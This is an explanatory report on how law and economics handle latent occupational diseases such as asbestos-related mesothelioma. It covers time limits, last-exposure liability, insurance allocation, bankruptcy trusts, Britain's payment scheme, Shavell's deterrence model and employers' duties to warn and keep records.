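Goodrich also objected that it had been safe from liability since 1976, and that removing this protection would violate its right to due process under the state constitution. The court agreed that the legislature could not have revived Martin's expired claim for benefits. But the ban on lawsuits was a separate defence, which Goodrich could acquire only once Martin discovered his illness, and he discovered it seven months after the law changed. The Seventh Circuit's *Candice Martin v. Goodrich Corporation* (2025) then allowed the lawsuit to proceed.

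The Illinois law therefore covers exposure from long ago, but only if the worker discovers the illness after May 2019. Many other states have neither a ruling like *Tooey* nor a statute like this one. A worker there who falls ill too late to receive benefits may also have no right to sue the employer.

### Certainty for employers, compensation for workers

Employers say these changes take away what they received in the bargain. They gave up their old defences and accepted liability without fault, and in return they expected to know how much they might owe and for how long. Wecht regarded the deadlines as part of that exchange. The University of Pittsburgh said that workers' compensation insurance was unavailable for claims like Herold's and that its general liability insurance did not cover them, so damages might come out of money for teaching and research. Clark argued in 1980 that if employers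 had to pay for both systems, legislators might set lower benefits for everyone.

The majority in *Herold* answered that "when there is no possibility of compensation, the Grand Bargain is no bargain". It also thought the university had exaggerated its risk, because a worker who sues must prove negligence and causation and may recover nothing.

The employers' best argument is that an employer that relied on the ban in 1976 cannot go back and buy insurance for that year. But someone has to bear the cost of the illness, and a worker who did not know of the danger had even less opportunity to insure against it. Wecht had a stronger argument about what the Pennsylvania legislature intended. The 1939 act exempts four dust diseases from its deadline, which suggests that legislators understood latency and chose which diseases to exempt. The majority relied instead on the act's purpose of compensating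 workers, and on the risk that leaving them with no remedy would breach the state constitution. It also noted that the legislature had not reversed *Tooey* in the decade since.

A state could instead abolish the deadlines and pay ordinary benefits however late the disease appeared. Workers would receive compensation without proving fault, and employers would keep their protection from lawsuits but would have to fund claims arising decades after the work. Under the Illinois and Pennsylvania rules, a worker who falls ill just before the deadline receives limited benefits and cannot sue. A worker who falls ill just after it can seek full damages, but has to prove what the employer did wrong decades earlier and find a company or insurer that can still pay.

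## Who pays decades later, and what delay does to prevention

By the time a slow disease appears, the employer responsible may be insolvent or impossible to trace. The money may then come from a later employer, an old insurer, a trust holding a bankrupt company's money, or the insurance industry as a whole. These arrangements compensate sick people, but they also move the cost away from the employer that allowed the exposure, which weakens one of the main reasons employers have to control hazards.

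### The last employer to expose the worker

When several employers have exposed a worker to the same hazard, the Iowa Code's *Last exposure — employer liable* (2025) makes the last one to do so liable for workers' compensation benefits. American lawyers call this the last-injurious-exposure rule. The Supreme Court of Ohio (2006) said the rule usually applies when a worker has had a series of employers and the disease has a long latency, as asbestosis does. Colorado's version, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Last employer liable*, also bars the last employer and its insurer from recovering anything from earlier ones.

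Under the rule, a worker doesn't have to prove which employer caused the disease, the question on which Edwin Matthews lost in the Court of Appeal. But if a man works in a shipyard's dust for thirty years and then in a garage's for six months, his whole claim is charged to the garage. The usual defence is that the costs even out because each employer is last for some workers and not for others, but this is true only among similar employers. A firm that trains apprentices and loses them at 25 will rarely be the last to expose anyone, so it will rarely pay.

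The last-exposure rule can also hurt experienced workers, because it gives employers a reason to avoid hiring people whom others have already exposed. This is the opposite of the incentive that worried Lord Bingham in *Fairchild*. Ott Law's *Norman L. Endicott, Jr. v. Display Technologies, Inc* summarises a Missouri case about three illnesses from repetitive motion. A state commission had held one employer liable for the first two and a later employer, GTI, liable for the third. The state's highest court reversed that decision because GTI was the last to expose Endicott to the hazard before he filed his claim.

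With mesothelioma, the last exposure may have come too late to cause the disease. In *State ex rel. Pilkington North America, Inc. v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (FindLaw), Donald Stein had worked for one glass company from 1947 to 1988 and learned in 2003 that he had mesothelioma. Ohio's state fund insured the company until 1970, and the company insured itself after that. The claim was assigned to the self-insured period, and a dispute over who should pay reached the state's highest court. The UK Supreme Court's figures imply that at least 35 years usually pass between the exposure that causes mesothelioma and its diagnosis. If so, Stein's disease probably came from asbestos he breathed before about 1968.

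Employers can sometimes avoid liability by showing that they never exposed the worker to the hazard. Claims Journal's *Court* (2010) describes a dispute over a worker named McAllister. Two judges accepted that his last employer, Lockheed, had shown this, and held an earlier one, Albina, liable instead. Albina appealed, and the appeal court said that judges should compare the employers' evidence, and that the last employer pays if no employer's evidence is more persuasive.

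### Finding the right insurance policy

If a factory closed in 1975, the insurer that covered it in 1965 may still be in business and bound by the policy, but a sick worker first has to find out who that insurer was. Britain did not require employers to insure against injury and disease among their staff until legislation of 1969, and the Department for Work and Pensions' *Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme* (2025) acknowledges that tracing policies for slow diseases can be difficult.

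The next problem is which year's policy covers a disease that took decades to develop. In *Durham v BAI (Run Off) Ltd* (2012), the UK Supreme Court held that insurers had to pay under the policies in force at the time of the exposure. Many British policies covered injury "sustained" or disease "contracted" during the policy year, and some insurers had argued that a man who breathed asbestos in 1965 and developed a tumour in 2000 had sustained no injury in 1965. The court rejected this argument, which would have left him without cover under any employer's policy because he had retired by 2000.

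American courts have disagreed about similar wording in the policies of asbestos manufacturers. Suppose a worker breathed a company's asbestos from 1960 to 1970 and fell ill in 2000. Some courts would apply the policies in force from 1960 to 1970, and others the policy in force in 2000. In *Keene Corp. v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), the D.C. Circuit held that every policy from first exposure until the disease became apparent could apply. The choice can decide whether the company has any cover, because insurers widely excluded asbestos from new policies from the mid-1980s.

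Workers' compensation uses a simpler rule, under which the insurer at the time of the last exposure generally pays, according to IRMI's insurance glossary entry *last injurious exposure*. In 1997, Oregon's highest court applied the same idea to a worker with one employer and several insurers. Justice Graber wrote that the most recent insurer owes everything unless it can prove an exception, for example that conditions during its coverage could not have caused the disease.

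### Trusts for the victims of bankrupt companies

Johns-Manville, which Reba Rudkin had sued in California, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Many other asbestos companies followed, and Bates White, an economic consultancy, counted nearly 100 that filed at least partly because of asbestos claims. Most used section 524(g) of the US bankruptcy code, under which a company sets up a trust to pay present and future victims. The reorganised company can then keep trading, because anyone with an asbestos claim against it must go to the trust. More than 60 trusts are still active in 2026, according to *Asbestos Trust Funds*, a page by the claimants' law firm Simmons Hanly Conroy.

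The bankrupt company funds the trust, which receives at least 51% of the company's worth and more typically 80% or 90%, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Manville trust funds depleted*. Nobody knows how many people will fall ill, so paying early claims in full might leave nothing for later ones. Trustees therefore value each claim and pay only a percentage of it. Strand (2023), in *Three Asbestos Trusts Bump Up Payment Percentages*, reported that three trusts had raised that percentage to 16.5%, 45% and 58.6%.

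A worker who handled several companies' products can usually claim from several trusts. But the trusts mostly pay claims on behalf of manufacturers, so they are little help to someone harmed by a substance that only the employer made or used.

### Britain's fund of last resort

Since 2014, Britain has had a fund for people in Arthur Fairchild's position, the Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme. It pays people diagnosed with mesothelioma on or after 25 July 2012 if an employer negligently exposed them to asbestos and they have no employer or insurer left to sue. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme annual statistics April 2014 to March 2025* (2025), the scheme paid £30.4 million in 2024/25 to 220 people, roughly a tenth of the number who die of mesothelioma in a year.

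Insurers that now sell employers' liability cover pay for the Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme through a levy based on their market share. Timms set the total at £24 million in the ministerial statement *Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme Levy 2025-26*.

The amount a person receives depends on their age at diagnosis. The government raised every payment by 49% for people diagnosed on or after 4 November 2025, after more than ten years without a review. At age 75, the payment is now £211,996, compared with £142,279 for people diagnosed before that date, according to the law firm RWK Goodman (2025).

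Applicants may have to wait while others look for someone to sue. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme (DMPS) Oversight Committee Meeting* (2025) records 390 applications pending at the end of October 2025. Of these, 310 were at least three months old, and 197 of those were waiting for the result of a civil claim. Mesothelioma usually kills quickly, so some applicants will die before a decision is made, although dependants can receive the payment instead.

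The scheme covers no other disease. People with asbestosis who cannot claim from an employer have to rely on a much smaller lump sum from the state, which also makes payments for mesothelioma. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Asbestos compensation injustice ended for bereaved families* (2026) announced that, from 31 October 2026, families of workers who die before applying will receive as much as the worker would have.

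| Source of payment | Who funds it | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| American asbestos trusts | The bankrupt company | 16.5% to 58.6% of a claim's set value at three trusts in 2023 |
| Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme | Today's employers' liability insurers | £137,000 on average in 2024/25, before the 49% rise |
| British state lump sums | The government | About £17,700 on average to sick workers in 2025 |

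An insurer that entered the British market in 2015 pays the levy and probably passes some of the cost on to customers that never used asbestos. The levy is a reasonable way to pay people who would otherwise get little, but it cannot influence the firms that exposed them, because those firms no longer exist. An employer that exposes its staff to a new hazard today may also have closed before they make claims.

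### When rules prevent more harm than lawsuits

A company that expects to pay for the harm it does has a reason to prevent it. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares the threat of liability with safety rules set in advance. Which works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

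An employer usually knows more than a regulator about its own ladders, how much dust its machines make and what extracting that dust would cost. But its workers may fall ill long after they have left, so national health records may reveal a disease that no single employer would notice. Shavell thought regulators might have the advantage where understanding a risk takes medical or epidemiological expertise. The history of asbestos partly supports this, since Merewether and Price, who wrote the 1930 report, were government inspectors. However, Alcoa's own medical checks were finding signs of asbestos disease by 1953, and a regulator would have needed access to those results to act on them.

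Latent disease clearly favours regulation on the other two points that affect an employer's incentives. A company can lose no more in lawsuits than it owns, and the damage from a substance like asbestos can exceed that. Delay makes this worse, because the company can pay out its profits to shareholders long before anyone sues. Many victims also never sue. Shavell gives the example of a lung cancer that might have come from work, medical X-rays or natural causes. Britain's injury benefit scheme records only a small fraction of the lung cancers that asbestos causes.

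Lawsuits have an advantage over inspections in running costs, because a court is needed only if someone is harmed, while inspectors must visit safe workplaces as well as dangerous ones. This advantage is smaller when each claim requires reconstructing events from decades ago. In *Johnstone*, the experts had to argue over thousandths of a fibre-year of asbestos exposure at a garage where the claimant's wife had stopped working 36 years before the appeal judgment.

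In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the argument takes mathematical form. A company spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) that it will cause harm costing h. The best level of spending for society is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

x + p(x)h

The company faces a different total. If q is the chance that a victim sues and y is the value of the company's assets, it minimises:

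x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

If victims may not sue, or the harm exceeds the company's assets, harm counts for less in the second total and the company spends too little on care. A regulator can require more care, but in the model it does not know how much harm each company might do, so it has to set one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

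In Shavell's example, companies could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. When they had assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, lawsuits alone did better than regulation alone. Combining lawsuits with a modest minimum standard did better still, and the threat of being sued pushed most companies above the standard. When assets fell to $60,000 and the chance of being sued to 50%, the best policy was a stricter standard, and lawsuits added nothing to prevention. Latent disease is often closer to the second case, though lawsuits may still be worthwhile because they compensate victims.

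### A precaution that does not pay

Shavell's model leaves out the time between harm and payment. This example, with invented figures, includes that delay. A job gives each worker a 5% chance of a disease that will appear in 35 years and lead to damages of £200,000 in today's money. The expected harm is 5% of £200,000, or £10,000 per worker.

A company can cover a payment due in 35 years by investing a smaller sum now. At a discount rate of 4% a year, £10,000 due in 35 years is worth £10,000 / 1.04³⁵, or about £2,530, today. If a sick worker has only a 30% chance of a successful claim, the employer's expected cost is 30% of that, or about £760.

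Suppose an extraction system would remove the risk at a cost of £2,000 per worker. Installing it is worthwhile because it prevents £2,530 of harm, but the employer would lose £1,240 per worker. The table separates the effect of delay from the effect of failed claims.

| Employer's expected cost per worker | Every claim succeeds | 30% of claims succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Damages due immediately | £10,000 | £3,000 |
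| Damages due in 35 years | £2,530 | £760 |

The system would pay for itself unless a long delay is combined with a low chance of a successful claim. Neither alone is enough to put the employer off, but they tend to occur together, because the longer a disease takes to appear, the more likely it is that records, witnesses and employers will have disappeared.

Courts could in theory make up for the failed claims by awarding more in the successful ones. With a 30% success rate, damages of about £667,000 would raise the employer's expected cost to £2,530. This would work only if the company still existed and could pay.

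At a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 4%, the same harm is worth about £5,940 today, so society should be willing to spend far more on preventing it. A company that wants a 10% return on its money would value its expected liability at about £107.

### Other reasons for an employer to take care

An insurer that expects to pay future claims can insist on better ventilation or charge a dusty factory more now, which brings part of the cost of harming workers forward. Insurance also helps when an employer becomes insolvent, because the policy can outlast the company. But an insurer has no reason to charge for claims that will fail. If compulsory insurance doubled the success rate of claims in the illustration to 60%, the expected cost would be £1,520, still less than the extraction system. The system would pay for itself only if the success rate reached 79%. For premiums to encourage prevention,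 the insurer must also know about the risk and adjust its price to each employer's precautions.

A company known for harming its workers may struggle to recruit staff or keep customers. This gives it a strong reason to prevent accidents, which people hear about at once. That reason is weaker for a latent disease, because the managers who saved money on ventilation may have retired before anyone connects the illness with the factory.

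Criminal penalties avoid the delay if a prosecutor can act on the exposure itself, as British law allows. They can also reach individual managers, who cannot escape by closing the company. In the illustration, if an employer had a 5% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed £24,800 per worker to make the precaution worth its cost. With more inspections, a smaller fine would be enough. Because the penalties depend on safety rules and people to enforce them, they are better seen as part of Shavell's case for regulation than as an objection to it.

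The most important objection from economics is that if workers know about a risk, an employer must either reduce it or offer higher wages to attract them. In the illustration, the harm is worth £2,530 today, and workers can expect to recover £760 of it through claims. A fully informed worker who discounted the future at the same rate would want at least £1,770 extra to take the job. The danger would then cost the employer the full £2,530 in wages and damages, so the £2,000 system would pay for itself.

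*The Value of a Statistical Life* (W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy, 2003) reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries and found evidence of such wage premiums. The median American estimate was about $7 million per expected death, which means that workers whose annual risk of death was 1 in 10,000 higher earned about $700 more a year. But dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many other ways, and the results depend on how researchers allow for this. *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited* (Peter Dorman and Paul Hagstrom, 1998) took fuller account of differences between industries and found convincing evidence of a premium only for union members. Many non-union workers in dangerous jobs earned less than similar workers in safe ones.

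Most of this research concerns fatal accidents, which workers can see or hear about. A worker cannot judge the risk of a latent disease by watching colleagues, because those who will fall ill still look healthy. Viscusi and Charles O'Connor (1984), in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, tested the effect of warnings by showing chemical workers a hazard label and asking them to imagine that the substance would replace the chemicals they used. Workers who saw a label for asbestos or TNT rated the job as more dangerous and wanted more pay.

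Wages therefore encourage prevention only to the extent that workers know the risk. If the workers in the illustration believed that their chance of disease was 1% instead of 5%, they would ask for only about £355 extra. The danger would then cost the employer about £1,115, and the employer would save money by leaving the dust in the air. Workers would have to believe the risk was at least 3.5% before the extraction system paid for itself, and few could estimate it that high unless someone had measured the dust and told them what it could do.

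## The duty to tell workers about a hazard and to record their exposure

An employer can warn workers only of a danger it knows about or could have discovered. For a disease that takes forty years to appear, a court may have to work out what a careful manager would have read in the 1950s. If the exposure came before the danger was foreseeable, the claim fails, even if everyone agrees that the employer's dust may have killed the worker.

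### What a reasonable employer should have known

English courts still use a test from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968). Mineral oil had soaked a factory worker's clothes every day for years, and he died of cancer of the scrotum. The company knew that the oil carried this risk, but it had not told the workforce or arranged regular medical examinations. His widow won. The judge compared the company with a reasonable and prudent employer "taking positive thought for the safety of his workers", and set out what that involves:

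- An employer may follow a general practice that has caused no harm, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that the practice is clearly bad.
- Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date and not be too slow to act.
- An employer that knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions.
- The employer must weigh how likely and how serious an injury is against the cost, inconvenience and probable effect of the precautions.

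Hughes Aircraft's ignorance helped it defend against a claim of concealment in California, but under the *Stokes* test ignorance is a defence only if a reasonable employer would also have been ignorant.

Whether an employer is liable for hearing loss can depend on when the worker was exposed to the noise. Government guidance of 1972 recommended a limit of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory from 1971 to 1989 at about 85 decibels, which is about a third of the sound energy at 90, and lost a little of her hearing. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held by three votes to two that an average employer could rely on the 1972 limit until the late 1980s, and then had two years to act. Liability therefore began on 1 January 1990, after Mrs Baker's exposure had ended, so her claim failed.

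Two other companies in the case had understood by the start of 1983 that noise below 90 decibels would damage some workers' hearing. They were potentially liable from 1985, five years before the other employers. The dissenting judges would have made all the employers liable from the late 1970s, because enough had been published by 1976 to show the risk, and ear protectors were inexpensive. The majority's approach gives employers a clear standard, but it can make a company that looks into a risk liable years before a competitor that reads only the official guidance.

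### Different dates for different doses of asbestos

British courts have repeatedly reviewed the history of asbestos research to decide what employers should have known. The Court of Appeal did so in *White v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2024), which dealt with two deaths from mesothelioma.

| Year | Publication or rule | What it told employers |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | Merewether and Price's report | Years of heavy dust scar the lungs. The authors found scarring in 81% of asbestos workers with 20 or more years in the job and in none of the 89 with less than five |
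| 1931 | Asbestos Industry Regulations | Asbestos factories must extract dust, with an exemption for some occasional work of up to eight hours a week |
| 1955 | Doll's study | Long, heavy exposure can cause lung cancer |
| 1960 | Wagner's study of a South African mining area | Asbestos may cause mesothelioma |
| October 1965 | Newhouse and Thompson's London study, which the Sunday Times reported | Even light exposure may cause mesothelioma |

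Thomas White was a junior laboratory technician at a Liverpool hospital from 1949 to 1960. The asbestos mats under the Bunsen burners gave off dust when people moved or broke them. An expert estimated that White breathed 1 to 2 fibres per millilitre for up to 12 minutes a day, on three-quarters of his working days. Averaged over an eight-hour day, his exposure on those days was about 0.025 to 0.05 fibres per millilitre, and his total over eleven years was 0.2 to 0.4 fibre-years.

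That is at least a hundred times the dose that the judge accepted in Elaine Johnstone's case. The trial judge in White's case found that it had materially increased his risk, which Johnstone's husband had failed to prove in her case. White's family still lost, because a reasonable hospital in the 1950s would not have foreseen that so little dust could injure anyone.

Derek Cuthbert worked on a school building site between about 1956 and 1959, where he was sometimes near carpenters cutting asbestos boards and swept up for perhaps ten minutes a day. His lawyers argued that nobody then knew of a safe level of asbestos, so his employer should have kept the dust as low as was reasonably practicable. This argument has some force, since not knowing whether a level is safe is different from knowing that it is. But the trial judge thought the warnings of the time concerned asbestosis and workers who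 breathed in a lot of dust. Merewether and Price had believed that some minimum amount was necessary to cause the disease. The Court of Appeal dismissed both families' appeals.

The law firm DAC Beachcroft titled its note on the decision *Bringing down the curtain on a class of mesothelioma claims* (2024), and that class is limited to light exposure before the end of October 1965. For later exposure, even meeting an official guideline may not be enough. Bussey, who worked for a heating company, cut asbestos cement pipes and handled asbestos rope in the 1960s, and his exposure was below a level in government guidance of 1970. According to *Court of Appeal unanimously allows Claimant's appeal*, by the barristers' chambers 12KBW, the trial judge thought this bound him to reject the claim. The Court of Appeal held in 2018 that the guidance was not a universal test of what an employer should have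 foreseen.

### What the asbestos companies kept quiet

These dates depend on what had been published, and some asbestos companies tried to limit what was. In 1935, an editor of the American trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Sumner Simpson, president of the asbestos manufacturer Raybestos, for permission to run an article on asbestosis. She noted that he had always asked the magazine to publish nothing on the disease "for certain obvious reasons". Five days later, Simpson wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos" the better off they were. Brown replied that he agreed. The letters appear in a 1978 news report that Common Dreams (2024) reproduces.

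Companies also saw research before it was public. In October 1948, an executive at another asbestos company thanked Brown for a copy of a laboratory's report on its asbestos dust experiments and for Brown's comments on it. The letter, marked confidential, is now in the online archive ToxicDocs (1948). A year later, another of Brown's correspondents was still asking when and where the report would be published (ToxicDocs, 1949). The letters show that Johns-Manville had the findings long before most employers or workers could, though they do not prove that anyone suppressed the research.

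The Simpson letters make it very hard for either company to argue that it had not heard of asbestosis by 1935. They are less useful for fixing the date when employers in general should have known, because the British government had published Merewether and Price's report five years earlier. They also do not show that anyone knew about mesothelioma or the danger of light exposure. They help claimants mainly as evidence that the silence was deliberate, which can support a claim for punitive damages.

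They also show a weakness in the *Stokes* test. An employer may rely on general practice in its industry, but that practice depends on what employers could read. A contractor who bought insulation and learned about it from *Asbestos* magazine would have read nothing about asbestosis. If that contractor was reasonably ignorant, a worker's best claim may be against the company that made the insulation.

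### The manufacturer's own duty to warn

Clarence Borel installed insulation in Texas and elsewhere from 1936 to 1969. At the end of a day his clothes were so dusty that he could barely pick them up without raising a cloud. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed that it dissolved in their lungs. He developed asbestosis and mesothelioma, sued eleven manufacturers, and died before the trial.

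In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a verdict against six insulation manufacturers for $79,436, less earlier settlements. The court held manufacturers to an expert's knowledge of their own products, which includes a duty to follow the research and test the products. The manufacturers had argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968, but none of the six had tested how its insulation affected the people installing it.

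The manufacturers' best evidence was a 1945 survey of naval shipyards that found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of the men surveyed had worked in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes longer than that to show. In a study published in 1965, Irving Selikoff and colleagues examined 1,522 insulation workers and found signs of asbestosis in almost half of them, and in more than 90% of those with over forty years' experience.

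The manufacturers also said that warning the workers was the contractors' job. The court replied that manufacturers must give a warning likely to reach the people who use the product, even when there is an employer in between, because a worker has the right to decide whether to take the risk. Some packages had carried a caution since 1964 that breathing asbestos "in excessive quantities over long periods of time may be harmful", with advice to avoid breathing the dust. The court called that advice "black humor", because insulation workers could not avoid the dust. The caution also omitted the risk of death.

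The California Supreme Court decided in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991) that a manufacturer need not warn of a hazard that no scientist yet knows about. The vote was six to one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Makers of Hazardous Products Get Legal Shield* (1991).

Courts have disagreed about whether manufacturers must warn of asbestos that others add to their products. Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries served on US Navy ships with pumps, turbines and blowers that needed asbestos insulation or parts to work properly. The manufacturers delivered much of this equipment without asbestos, and the Navy added it later. Both men developed cancer and died. The companies that made the asbestos had gone bankrupt and the Navy was apparently immune, so the families sued the equipment makers.

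In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that an equipment maker must warn if its product requires a part that the maker knows, or has reason to know, is likely to make the finished product dangerous, and if the maker has no reason to think that users will realise this. The duty does not arise merely because the maker could foresee someone adding asbestos. The ruling applies only to maritime law. On land, states can set a different rule, and the California Supreme Court had already refused to hold pump and valve makers liable for other companies' asbestos in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012).

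Justice Gorsuch, dissenting in *DeVries*, asked whether a seller of hot dog buns would have to warn about processed meat. He feared that people would ignore all warnings if there were too many, and that asbestos suppliers would take less care if others shared their duty. The first worry does not fit these facts well, since the equipment needed asbestos to function and one notice would have covered it. His complaint about fairness is stronger, because companies that sold turbines decades ago cannot label them now, and the new duty can only make them pay damages.

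### What employers must tell workers now

American regulators have since turned the warning into a routine. Under the Hazard Communication Standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), information about a dangerous chemical passes from its maker to the worker in stages:

1. The manufacturer or importer works out which hazards the chemical has.
2. It labels the container with the product's name, a signal word such as "Danger", hazard symbols, statements of the hazards and precautions, and its own contact details.
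3. It supplies a safety data sheet with 16 sections, which cover health effects, exposure limits and protective measures among other things.
4. The employer lists the hazardous chemicals on site, keeps a written plan, and makes the sheets available to workers during every shift.
5. The employer trains workers when they are first assigned to work with hazardous chemicals, and again when a new kind of hazard arrives.

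OSHA's separate asbestos rules require labels that say plainly that asbestos may cause cancer and damages the lungs, which the 1964 caution did not.

OSHA revised its general hazard communication standard in 2024, changing the rules on classification, labels, data sheets and training, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *More Time to Comply* (2026). OSHA's *HCS 2024 Compliance date extension notice* (2026) extended the remaining deadlines by four months in January 2026 so that the agency could publish guidance first. Employers had until 20 November 2026 to update their workplace labels and programmes and to train workers on newly identified hazards, according to *OSHA Extends Compliance Deadlines for HazCom Standard* (2026) by AIHA, a professional association for workplace health specialists.

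The standard deals with chemicals, so it does not cover noise, vibration or the pace of work. British law covers risks of any kind. The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 require every employer to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to its staff, and to review it if there is reason to think it is out of date. An employer with five or more staff must write down the main findings. Employers must then give workers information they can understand about the risks and the measures against them.

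The British duty is wider but less definite, because an employer has to notice a risk before assessing it, whereas a chemical supplier has a list of hazard classes to work through. Inspectors enforce both sets of rules, and a worker generally cannot sue just because an employer broke one. In a British negligence claim, though, the regulations are useful evidence of what a reasonable employer would have done.

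### Records that have to outlast the job

Workers who have been warned about what a substance can do may still not know how much of it they have breathed. The American rule on exposure and medical records, 29 CFR 1910.1020, gives workers access to any measurements of their own exposure. If there are none, they can see those of colleagues doing similar work. Employers must tell workers about these rights when they start and every year after that. In Great Britain, the Control of Asbestos Regulations 2012 set the rules for asbestos.

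| | United States | Great Britain, asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure measurements | At least 30 years | At least 40 years if the worker must have a health record, otherwise 5 |
| Medical or health records | Length of employment plus 30 years | At least 40 years from the last entry |
| Worker's access | Normally within 15 working days, free of charge | On reasonable notice |
| If the employer closes | A successor takes the records. If there is none, the employer must remind current staff of their rights three months before closing | The employer must notify HSE and offer it the health records |

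Mesothelioma can take more than thirty years to appear, so records kept for only thirty years may be gone when a worker falls ill. Suppose a worker first breathes asbestos in 1995, leaves the job in 2000 and falls ill in 2035. An American employer could have thrown away the 1995 measurements in 2025 and the medical file in 2030. A British employer would have to keep the health record until at least 2040, although British employers need not keep health records for people who do only occasional work with very little asbestos. The American records rule requires employers to preserve measurements but not to make them. Other rules require measurements for asbestos and some other substances, but employers may have no measurements to preserve for a hazard that no such rule covers.

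Richard Devall's case shows how a claim can depend on memory when there are no exposure records. He died of mesothelioma in 2022, having told doctors that he could not recall working with asbestos. His widow blamed the four months he spent in 1965 as an apprentice at Sizewell A, a nuclear power station then under construction. Her main witness was John Bryant, a fellow apprentice who had worked at a different power station. In court, Bryant remembered Devall mentioning that men were still insulating the turbines, but did not remember him saying what they used, how close they were or whether there was dust. The parties had agreed damages of £215,081 if the employer was liable.

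In *Christine Devall & Ors v English Electric Company Limited* (2026), the High Court judge stressed how unreliable memories are after sixty years, especially when a witness has family ties to one side. Mr Devall left Sizewell in July 1965, three months before the London study appeared, so his family accepted that they needed to prove he had been near workers mixing dry asbestos, which releases far more dust than applying the wet paste. Given the findings about his exposure, the judge did not need to decide what the employer should have foreseen. The law firm Clyde & Co reported another case that year in *Dilks v. Secretary of State for Energy and Climate Change* (2026), in which a judge found the witnesses' evidence too thin to infer that a man had breathed asbestos at several collieries.

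Under the rule in *Keefe*, a judge can hold missing noise readings against an employer. The rule gives little help with exposure in 1965, because most employers then had no duty to take readings. A single sheet of dust measurements from the turbine hall might have decided Devall's case either way.

### What a warning can and cannot do

Borel testified that if he had known how dangerous the dust was, he would have "gotten out of it". Other workers might stay and ask for more money, or stop smoking because it compounds their risk of lung cancer. A worker who knows about an exposure can also tell a doctor, which Devall could not do. Early warning helps someone with early asbestosis, who can still avoid further dust, much more than someone with mesothelioma.

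Telling workers about a hazard can also affect when the time limit for suing starts. A warning alone does not start it, because a healthy worker has no injury to discover. But an employee who has had yearly training on asbestosis and then becomes breathless will find it harder to claim that he did not know the cause. The clarity of the information also matters. In 1964 a doctor told Borel that his X-rays were cloudy and that his job might be the reason, but the Fifth Circuit still counted his time from 1969, when doctors first diagnosed asbestosis.

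That 1964 conversation also shows that a worker who knows of a hazard may have little choice about staying. The doctor advised Borel to avoid asbestos dust as much as he could, but Borel went on installing insulation, his only trade since 1936, for another five years. The manufacturers said he had accepted the risk, but the court found evidence that his decision to stay was neither voluntary nor unreasonable. Medical checks can leave workers with a similar problem. At Johnson Matthey, two men lost their jobs because of their results.

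English courts have long held that workers do not consent to a job's dangers merely by staying in it. In *Smith v Baker & Sons* (1891), a quarryman kept drilling although he knew that a crane was swinging stones over his head, and one fell on him. The House of Lords held that knowing of the danger did not mean he had agreed to bear it. The same principle applies to dust, because the employer decides whether to install an extractor, while the worker can usually decide only whether to leave. The Control of Asbestos Regulations therefore require an employer to prevent exposure where reasonably practicable, and otherwise to reduce it as far as reasonably practicable, however thoroughly it has warned its staff.

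## Protective equipment and its place among safety measures

Safety regulators expect employers to try protective measures in a particular order, which specialists call the hierarchy of controls. Every level of the hierarchy can be used against asbestos.

| Measure | Asbestos example |
|---|---|
| Remove | Strip asbestos out of a building, or ban new uses of it |
| Replace | Fit brake linings made of another material |
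| Isolate | Wet the material, enclose the work and extract the dust where it arises |
| Change the work | Keep other people out and spend less time on dusty tasks |
| Protective equipment | Give the worker a respirator |

Measures near the top depend less on people behaving correctly. Asbestos-free brakes protect even a mechanic who is tired, badly trained or in a hurry. A respirator protects only the person wearing it, and only while it fits and stays on. At Elaine Johnstone's garage, masks could have protected the mechanics, but the dust would still have drifted towards her office.

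### Bans and substitutes

Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and chrysotile, the last type in wide use, in 1999. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit struck down the ban in 1991. The EPA's second attempt, *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024), covers only chrysotile and takes effect in stages. The ban on commercial use of new asbestos brakes began in November 2024. Chlorine plants have until May 2029 to stop using asbestos filters, though companies converting several plants can keep using them at some plants until 2032 or 2036.

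EPA estimated that asbestos-free brakes cost about $5 more each and that converting the eight remaining chlorine plants would require investing about $3 billion. It valued the cancer prevention from the rule at about $6,000 a year, counting only the uses it could measure. That figure is small partly because American consumption of raw asbestos had already fallen to less than 0.1% of its early-1970s peak. The statute requires EPA to ignore cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable.

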